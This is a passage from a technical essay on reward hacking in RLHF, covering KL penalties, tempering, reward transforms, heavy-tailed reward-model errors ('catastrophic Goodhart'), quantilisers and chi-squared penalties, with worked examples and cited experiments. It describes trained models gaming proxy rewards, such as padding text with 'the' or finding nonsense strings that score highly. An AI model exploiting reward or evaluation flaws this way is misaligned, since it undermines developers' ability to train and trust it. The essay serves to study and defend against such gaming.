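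### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various sizes, the model reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence from the base model, but its true score still depended only on that divergence. The penalty made the true score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

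An idealised calculation shows why a penalty and early stopping might be so similar. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(εr(x)), for some small ε, and then rescales. After k steps, the probability of answer x is proportional to π0(x) exp(kεr(x)), which is the posterior for β = 1/(kε). In this case, stopping sooner has exactly the same effect as raising β, and both are forms of tempering.

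Real reinforcement learning only roughly follows this path. The posterior has the highest expected proxy reward of any model at a given KL divergence, so the penalised runs probably ended up closer to it. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no gain in true value.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the true score fell. Gao and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the proxy is the true value plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. The expected true value then rises with the proxy score along a straight line with slope

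Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a gain of 2 in proxy score corresponds to a gain of 1 in true value. A developer who took the scores literally would get half the improvement they expected, but more optimisation would never make the model worse. The true score did fall, so the proxies must have had another kind of error, such as occasional very large errors or errors mainly near the top of the scale. Tempering then helps by keeping the model among answers where the score is still informative, as in the three-answer example.

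### Why statisticians temper

Statisticians write the power in a tempered update as η and often call it the learning rate. At η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that Bayesian inference without tempering can fail badly even in a simple problem.

Each data point depends on a coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore zero everywhere. The statistical model contains this flat line, along with polynomials of degree up to 50, and the prior gives the flat line a substantial probability. The only error in the model is the assumption that the noise is equally large for every point, when half the points have none.

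With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian updating fits a curve that wiggles and predicts badly. As more data arrive, the posterior moves to even more complicated polynomials. The noiseless points at x = 0 cause this. A mixture of many curves can predict a very small spread there and so score well on those points, even though most of its curves are far from the truth.

Grünwald's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the points in order, forms the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and measures how badly a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior would predict the next point, on average over draws. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. Ordinary Bayesian methods would score the average of the hypotheses' predictions instead, so a mixture of bad curves could score well. In this example, SafeBayes picks an η of about 0.4 and predicts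 very well. However, it learns more slowly by a factor of roughly 1/η, so an η of 0.4 requires about two and a half times as much data.

Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material describes two cases where tempering doesn't help. In the first, the prior gives too little probability to the good hypotheses, which in reward training corresponds to a bad base model. In the second, the likelihood measures something other than what the user cares about, which corresponds to a reward that measures the wrong thing, and the likelihood itself has to change. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) makes a similar point about large samples, where the tempered and ordinary posteriors converge on the same hypotheses if they converge at all.

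Overconfidence is particularly harmful when a model's predictions determine where to look next. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) studies a method for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. The method measures wherever its model predicts an improvement, so the measurements pile up around the current best point, and the model can become overconfident there. In one example, a run with the likelihood raised to the power 0.1 had found the region of the highest peak by the tenth round, while runs with powers of 0.5 and 1 were still on a lower peak. Li and Luo also prove that lowering the power has a drawback, so the smallest power isn't always best. Reward training has a similar feedback loop, since it steers the model being trained toward the answers the reward model scores highest.

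However, a single power scales every score gap by the same factor. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, whether their scores differ by 1 or by 4. The evidence justifies a shift in log-odds of 0.85 in both cases, which requires β = 1.2 for a gap of 1 and β = 4.7 for a gap of 4. This reward needs a correction that shrinks larger gaps more. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes the same difficulty in statistics, where one learning rate can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

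### From odds to probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive such a correction in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by specifying the event that the update should condition on. If G is the event that an answer is good, the likelihood should be P(G | answer). Training on a score u uses exp(u/β) as the likelihood, which equals P(G | answer) when β = 1 and u = log P(G | answer).

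Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, and they are log-odds, not log-probabilities. If r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, exp(r(y) − r_ref) is the odds that a rater prefers y to the reference. Training on the raw score at β = 1 therefore multiplies the prior by odds, where Bayes' rule requires a probability. The two are almost equal when they are small, but odds can rise without limit past one, the maximum for a probability.

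Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The score to train on is then

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

u rises at about the same rate as r when r is far below the reference, so training still strongly favors improving bad answers, but u flattens just below zero when r is far above it. The update at β = 0.5 conditions on two raters independently preferring the answer to the reference.

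The difference is largest among excellent answers. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw score multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. The transformed score multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A person might hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

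The transform also changes what happens when developers add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each count, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the excellent result makes up for the poor one. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities instead, giving 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. (This treats the two judgements of an answer as independent.)

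### Testing the transform

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, using raw and transformed scores with many penalty weights. For helpfulness, they set the reference reward for each prompt at the 85th percentile of rewards for the base model's answers. For harmlessness, they used the reward for a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They compared the results using two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a larger version of PaLM 2 prompted to choose the better answer.

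Both judges preferred the models trained on transformed scores at every KL divergence from the base model. These models wrote fewer answers with very low or very high scores. They also relied much less on two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the reference without taking the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because constants cancel. Taking the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than using the raw score.

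No people judged the trained models, and the larger reward model learned from the same raters as the proxy, so it would share the raters' mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the transform reduces a small reward model's own mistakes, but weak evidence about mistakes it learned from the raters.

The three-answer example shows what the transform can and can't do. The reference reward is 1, the good answer's score, because that is the 85th percentile of the base model's scores. The probability of beating the reference is 0.50 for the good answer, 0.27 for the mediocre one and 0.88 for the hack. The table compares the two scores at several values of the exponent, 1/β.

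| Exponent | Hack, raw score | True value, raw score | Hack, transformed score | True value, transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.57 | 2% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.04 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.97 | 15% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 100% | −1.00 | 65% | −0.30 |

Comparing results at the same exponent makes the transform look slightly better than it is, because the transform shrinks every gap between scores and so weakens the whole update. But the best achievable true value also rises, from 0.59 to 0.71, which tempering alone could not do. The transform cuts the hack's lead over the good answer from 2 to 0.57, while the good answer's lead over the mediocre one falls only from 1 to 0.62.

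The hack still has the highest score, so it still overtakes the good answer, but at an exponent of 6.9 instead of 1.96. With a reference reward of 3, it overtakes at 2.7, because most answers then lie on the steep part of the curve, where the transform has little effect.

### When every rater agrees

Overconfidence can also enter earlier, when developers fit the reward model. If every rater who saw two answers chose the same one, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when that answer wins with probability 1, which requires an infinite gap between the scores. The gap remains infinite after dividing by β, so the fitted update eliminates the losing answer however strong the KL penalty is. Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that it arises easily because datasets commonly contain just one comparison per prompt,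 which makes the recorded preference unanimous by default.

Even when several raters all prefer the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the preference is certain. In the three-answer example, where a rater prefers the hack to the good answer 88% of the time, five raters would all choose the hack 53% of the time. The reward gap that best fits those unanimous choices is infinite, instead of 2.

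In practice, a reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, which usually keeps its scores finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* reports Azar and colleagues' observation that direct alignment methods lose this protection when they drop the reward model, and can end up always giving the same answer. Gao and colleagues' proxies also learned from artificially certain labels, since the labels always favored the answer the large reward model scored higher, however small the difference. The researchers later rescaled the proxies' scores to match the large model's actual confidence.

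Azar and colleagues' solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the fitted score with p(y), the probability that y beats an answer drawn from some fixed distribution. The ideal model then gives y a probability proportional to π0(y) exp(p(y)/β). Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, the update can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5. The log-sigmoid transform, by contrast, limits only the gains, so an answer that always loses to the reference still has a transformed score of minus infinity and ends up with zero probability.

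IPO's guarantee applies to the ideal model, which training may not produce. The training loss pushes the log-odds between the two answers in each recorded comparison toward a finite target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that this constrains only the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. A model can match every target and still drift far from the base model on everything else it might write.

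### Setting the strength with trusted labels

A developer still has to decide how strong the update should be. Jewson stresses that a score which isn't a log-probability has an arbitrary scale. Doubling it leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the posterior more concentrated. Statisticians call the strength of the update the learning rate, and have proposed many rules for choosing it, including a posterior predictive check. However, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard Gaussian linear model, the check can't distinguish one learning rate from another. For language models, a more direct approach is to get trustworthy judgements of some answers and choose the learning rate that would have worked best on them.

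*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, which does this for best-of-n and similar procedures that choose among sampled answers without retraining the model. HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the selection strength at which a slight increase would neither raise nor lower the expected true score. For a soft version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(score/β), this is the point where true score and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers.

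The search is easy if true value has only one peak as the strength increases. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point, for any bounded measure of true value. But the theorem needs a further condition, that true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose answers in the top 10% by proxy score are good, but those in the top 0.1% are bad and those in the top one in a million are good again. Best-of-n then does well at n = 30, badly at n = 30,000 and well again at n = 30 million. A single peak is still a reasonable assumption for realistic values of n.

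One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. At n = 50, plain best-of-n picks an answer from that 5% about 92% of the time. From about n = 50 upward, the tuned soft version had an expected true score 10% higher than plain best-of-n. In a second test, which used reward models trained on labels from a larger reward model, the method again found good settings. Where the proxy always disagreed with the true score, the best strength was zero, which means using the base model unchanged.

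Best-of-n has an advantage when scores are inflated, because it uses only their order. It works the same way whether the hack's score is 3 or 300. In the three-answer example, best-of-5 picks the good answer 92% of the time and the hack 5%, for an expected true value of 0.87. With the raw scores, no value of β gets above 0.59. Best-of-n still does badly when n is large, and by n = 100 its expected true value is −0.27.

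Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also adjust how much to trust the base model. Their distribution is proportional to π0(x)^a exp(b·r(x)), and they fit both a and b on labelled examples. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", since the method can combine any number of models by adding their weighted log-probabilities or scores.

They tested it on multiple-choice science questions, using a base model that was right 63.4% of the time and an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set. They fitted the weights on 200 labelled questions and tested them on 4,041 others. As the reward became less accurate, the combination's performance fell gradually to the base model's, whereas following the reward alone would have meant copying its errors. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, which is about chance on these questions, the best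 b was negative, because a reward that is wrong this consistently is useful when its sign is reversed.

On school mathematics problems, they combined the scores of four small language models, again fitting the weights on 200 examples. When the weakest of the four wrote the candidate answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% for a single answer to 62.8% with the fitted weights. Most of that gain came from having many candidates to choose from, since the best ordinary best-of-n method reached 59.4%. When the strongest model wrote the candidates, the fitted weights scored 84.3% and best-of-n scored 84.5%.

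Two hundred labels help a lot if the reward's mistakes are common, but the labelled sample can miss rare mistakes, as with the covariance estimate. In the three-answer example, 13% of samples of 200 answers from the base model contain no hack, and the calibration then gives the largest n available. At n = 200, best-of-n would pick the hack 87% of the time.

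## Extreme scores that are mostly error

Rare errors do the most damage when they are large. If a reward model scores one answer far above the others, the answer may be excellent, or the score may contain a large error. To see which is more likely, we can write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask what a very high U implies about V.

### From score to value

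Suppose first that V and X are independent and that both average zero over the base model's answers. An answer with score u has true value v only if its error is exactly u − v. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given the score is therefore proportional to

(density of true value at v) × (density of error at u − v).

If V and the error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b respectively, the best estimate of V is the score u multiplied by a/(a + b), the factor that Gao and colleagues derived. With a = 1 and b = 3, the estimate is a quarter of the score, however high the score is.

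The answer is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle and also has a variance of 3, but for large x the probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/x³. The table compares the two kinds of error when V is still a bell curve with variance 1.

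| Proxy score | Estimate of V, bell-curve error | Estimate of V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed error, the estimate of true value peaks at a score between 3 and 4, then falls back to the average as the score rises. An answer that scores 100 needs an error of 100 if its true value is 0, and an error of 97 if its true value is 3. The smaller error is more than 10^42 times as likely under the bell curve, but only about 13% more likely under the heavy-tailed distribution, so with heavy-tailed error the score hardly helps to tell the two cases apart.

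Suppose we replace the raw scores with these estimates and update at β = 1. In the bell-curve case, this is the same as keeping the raw scores and raising β to 4, which is ordinary tempering. In the heavy-tailed case, the update multiplies an answer scoring 3 by about 2.7 and an answer scoring 100 by about 1.04. The raw score would multiply the second answer by e^100. No choice of β turns the raw update into this one, because the correct factor flattens and then falls as the score rises.

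Exponential error is the borderline case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error whose density falls as exp(−λx). For a score u and a true value v, the density of the error u − v is then proportional to exp(−λu) × exp(λv), and the first factor cancels because it is the same for every v. Once the score passes 1, a higher score gives no further information about the true value. With λ = 1, the estimate stays at 0.58 for all such scores, compared with an average true value of 0.50. They also find that true value and score become negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value.

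They also suggest a rough rule for such cases, which is to select no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the proxy's correlation with true value. A correlation of 0.99 then permits selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995.

### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model away from badly misjudged answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely when the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. However high the target for average proxy reward and however small the KL budget, some model reaches the target within the budget.

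The proof constructs such a model. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale everything else down slightly to make room. Scores above t are worth at least t each, so this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises while the gain remains. Since c can be any number, the gain can be arbitrarily large.

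For example, let P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the probability of a score above the threshold rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average score rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average still rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If P(U > t) were exp(−t), the same construction would raise the average by about 10 at either threshold, with a divergence of about 10.

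The result carries over from scores to language models because any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some choice of token probabilities. If the true value V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps its average near the base model's, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this possibility catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, and echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for losing a skill entirely. This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and value are independent. An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that the argument guarantees nothing if true value is also heavy-tailed.

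When reward is treated as a likelihood, the posterior's normalising constant Z is the base model's average of exp(U/β). If U is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every β, so there is no posterior for training to approach. A real model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so Z is finite, but a few of the highest-scoring texts can still account for nearly all of it.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow very large. If developers keep adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target, true value has a finite upper limit, and the researchers expect true value to end up near the base model's level.

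They tried the second arrangement on a language model with 1 billion parameters. A reward model's score served as the true value, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers add that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

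With light-tailed, independent error, the outcome is the opposite. The likelihood splits into two factors, exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and independence means that the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The trained model has exactly the true values it would have had if developers had trained it on V itself. As β goes to zero, the expected true value therefore grows without limit, provided the base model's own true values have no upper limit. The errors use up some of the KL budget and do no other harm. (For this to hold at every β, the error's tail must be lighter than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues leave independence out of the theorem's statement but list it as a requirement in their discussion.)

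### Filtering has the same weakness

Keeping only the answers that score above a threshold can lead to the same problem, even though it involves no exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the answers that pass returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

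The proof splits the true values into four ranges. Very low values are already rare, and the filter makes them rarer. In the middle range, where most answers are, passing requires an enormous error whatever the value, so the filter hardly changes the relative frequencies. Answers with a fairly large value and a fairly large error are rarer than answers with one enormous error. An enormous true value could also reach the threshold without a large error, but this is rarer still because true values have a lighter tail than errors.

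When the error's tail is light enough, the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. To reach a given threshold, an answer with value below some number c needs an error at least one unit larger than an answer with value above c + 1 needs, and at high thresholds that extra unit becomes extremely improbable. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the 2023 post from which the paper grew, illustrates this with the bell curve, where fewer than 1% of draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it.

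In a simulation of best-of-n with n up to 65,536, the true value of the selected answer rose steadily when the proxy's error followed a bell curve. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked between n = 100 and n = 1,000 and then declined in five of six cases, and peaked much later in the sixth. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, selection never produced a noticeable gain. In every case except the infinite-variance one, the errors had half the standard deviation of the true values, so the proxy would have looked good on ordinary answers.

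### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a much more realistic base model than random tokens, Starling's scores looked light-tailed.

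Sampling can't reach far into a tail, so the paper also reports a direct search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary samples would result in the same divergence. The search was far from exhaustive, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

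*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But the researchers also attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model by training a small language model to find token sequences, meaningful or not, that the reward model scored highly. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve, and the attacked model's score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

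This is weaker evidence for the theorem's premise than it may appear, because the theorem concerns scores under the base model, and these scores came from a model trained to find extremes. A tail can also be heavier than a bell curve's and still be light in the theorem's sense. But the experiment does show that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still give very high scores to nonsense.

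### When error depends on value

Gao and colleagues' true scores fell, which should not have happened if their reward models' error was light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value best explains the fall, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Error also depends on value in the three-answer example, where the scores are bounded but all 4 points of error belong to the worst answer.

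Even in the bell-curve case, a higher proxy reward can predict a lower true value if value and error are negatively correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lets the true value V and the error X, with variances a and b, have covariance c. The shrinkage factor is then (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The paper assumes that value varies more than error, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point.

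It is also not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value V follows a bell curve with variance 1. The error follows a bell curve with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from middling answers with large errors, and the expected true value approaches 1 as the score rises. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because, even within the middle range, answers with higher true values need smaller errors to reach the same score.) If the error had the same variance everywhere, the expected true value would grow without limit. Making the proxy more accurate for the best and worst answers therefore makes selection worse.

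When error is independent of true value, filtering for high scores can at worst bring the average true value back down to the base model's. It can fall further if the error depends on true value. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true value is never negative and averages 1 before filtering, and low-value answers tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the answers that pass falls towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this average falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value.

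A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* considered it implausible that error would be independent of true value in the cases people worry about most. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally informative, but it would stop being informative if the proposal were written with superhuman skill at manipulation, and the resulting error would not resemble random noise.

### One bad sentence in a million

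Filtering and exponential weighting differ in how they treat a single enormous error. In December 2022, the user LawrenceC gave an example in a comment on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. A million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000, and the base model writes each of them equally often.

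About 10,000 normal sentences score above 99. If we keep only sentences above that threshold, the adversarial one comes up about once in 10,000 draws, and the normal ones average 99.5.

Under exponential weighting, no β both keeps the adversarial sentence rare and usefully improves the normal ones. The adversarial sentence has weight exp(100,000/β), so it makes up half of the output at β of about 7,200 and 99.8% at β = 5,000. Making it as rare as the filter does requires β of about 21,700. At that β, a normal sentence scoring 100 is only 0.5% more likely than one scoring 0, and the average normal score rises from 50 to 50.04.

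The filter does well here because its likelihood is either zero or one, so a score of 100,000 gets the same weight as a score of 99.1. But it is only safe at moderate thresholds. About one draw in a hundred is adversarial when the threshold is 99.99, and every draw is when it is 100. Whether filtering is safer than reinforcement learning in general is a separate dispute, which depends on how closely training approaches the posterior.

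### Capping the score

LawrenceC's comparison assumes an unclipped reward. If we clip every score at 100 and use β = 10, the adversarial sentence appears about once in 100,000 draws and the normal sentences average 90. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. IPO's win probabilities are bounded, and the log-sigmoid transform caps scores from above.

The cap has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average reward makes things worse, because a model can reach the cap through rare, enormous scores with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Moving further from the base model then brings no more reward.

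Capping has a drawback when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed turning the threshold into a general rule for choosing actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. An agent that follows Taylor's rule, called a quantiliser, ranks the base distribution's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

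This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the proxy never underrates an action, the average overestimate can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee, due to Taylor, as

expected true value ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q,

where k is the average overestimate under the base distribution. No other rule can guarantee more if k is all we know about the errors.

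In the three-answer example, k is 0.04. At q = 0.5, the quantiliser picks the good answer 98% of the time and the hack 2%. This gives a true value of 0.96, exactly the guaranteed amount, while the best true value from tempering was 0.59. At q = 0.1 the quantiliser's true value is 0.80, and at q = 0.01 it always picks the hack.

Quantilising loses its guarantee if the proxy can underrate actions without limit as well as overrate them. Carey shows that imitating the base distribution is then the only method with any guarantee. If only the overestimates have a limit, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilising.

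Carey tested quantilising on three simulated control tasks with misleading rewards, by training agents to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, these agents outperformed reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. But they did clearly better than agents that imitated every demonstration on only one task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

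### Harsher penalties

One can also keep the score as it is and charge more for large changes in probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π, π0) = Σ π0(x) (π(x)/π0(x))² − 1.

Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of new to old probability, whereas KL takes its logarithm. In the power-law example above, the construction that added 15 to the average score has a KL divergence of 0.15 at the lower threshold and 0.0003 at the higher one. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and about 100 million at the higher one.

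Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that this penalty gives a guarantee about true value. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true value under the base model, and σU and σV their standard deviations. Then

(gain in V)/σV ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U)/σU − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

To see why, we can measure both rewards in standard deviations and split the proxy into r times the true value plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving from π0 to π changes the remainder's average by its covariance with π/π0. That covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of π/π0 is √χ². The argument requires finite variances and a positive r, but not independence or light tails.

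Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the optimal model under a limit on this divergence. It gives each answer a probability proportional to π0(x) × (U(x) − t) if the score exceeds a threshold t, which is set by the limit, and zero otherwise. Above the threshold, the factor multiplying π0(x) grows linearly with the score, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. With t = 0, the adversarial sentence makes up 0.2% of the output and the normal ones average 67. In the three-answer example, the same threshold gives the hack a probability of 5.7% and the model an average true value of 0.89. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.40.

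Developers need to know the correlation r to set the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the recommended strength as σU√(1 − r²), which is zero when the correlation is perfect. In the three-answer example, 37% of hundred-answer batches miss the hack. Those batches show a correlation of 1, so the formula gives a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. The chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a related family, the Rényi divergences, on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They made the proxy's tails heavier by raising its scores to powers of up to 10. Under KL, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while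 under the Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. But they used β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger overall penalty.

All of these limits on probability ratios make it hard to learn anything the base model rarely does. Suppose it writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts. Making that answer nearly certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A quantiliser would need q of one in a million, and the average error could then grow a millionfold. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to direct alignment, and its guarantee has the same limitation. The trained model may fall further short of a good model the less often the base model gives the good model's answers.

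## How to use a reward one is unsure of

A developer may know that a score is unreliable without knowing whether it is too high or too low. A reward model's score of 2 might then stand for a range of possible rewards, say a bell curve centred on 2 with a variance of 1. The update still needs a single number for each answer. The mean is an obvious choice. Hahami and colleagues derive two others, an optimistic score above the mean and a pessimistic score below it.

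### Three scores for one answer

The optimistic score follows from conditioning on the optimality event. If we knew an answer's reward r, the event would have probability exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, the probability of the event given the answer is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. An answer with a known reward s has the same likelihood if exp(s/β) equals that average, so the effective reward is

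β log E[exp(r/β)].

Because the exponential curves upwards, a reward above the mean raises the average by more than a reward equally far below the mean lowers it. Uncertainty therefore always raises the effective reward above the mean. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ + σ²/(2β).

For the pessimistic score, we imagine an adversary who replaces our beliefs p about the reward with a different distribution Q. The adversary wants the expected reward to be low but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

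minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q, p).

This is the training objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so it has the same kind of solution. The adversary chooses Q proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), and the total is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a bell curve, the effective reward equals μ − σ²/(2β). At β = 0.5, the adversary moves the example's mean from 2 to 0. The KL divergence is 2, so the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the effective reward is 0 + 1 = 1. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on the language model, but note that the two can differ.

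Now suppose the base model is equally likely to write this answer and another whose reward is known to be 2.5.

| Rule | Score of the uncertain answer | Its probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 3 | 73% |
| Expected reward | 2 | 27% |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 5% |

Only the optimistic rule ranks the uncertain answer higher. That answer's advantage grows as β falls, because the bonus for uncertainty is divided by β. At β = 0.1 the uncertain answer scores 7. The optimistic rule is dangerous because a reward model is usually least certain about answers unlike any in its training data, and one would expect many hacks among those answers.

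### Success as evidence about the reward

Correct conditioning favours an answer when its reward is uncertain because the optimality event is evidence about the reward as well as the answer. A student who hears only that an essay got top marks should suspect both that the essay was good and that the marker was lenient. That inference is sound if someone really gave the essay top marks. In reward training, no one has observed the optimality event, but the update still revises beliefs about the reward as if someone had.

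To see this in the formulas, suppose there are several possible reward functions r_k, with beliefs p(k) about which is right. The joint probability of function k, answer x and success is p(k) π0(x) exp(r_k(x)/β). Summing over the answers gives

P(k given success) ∝ p(k) Z_k, where Z_k = Σ π0(x) exp(r_k(x)/β).

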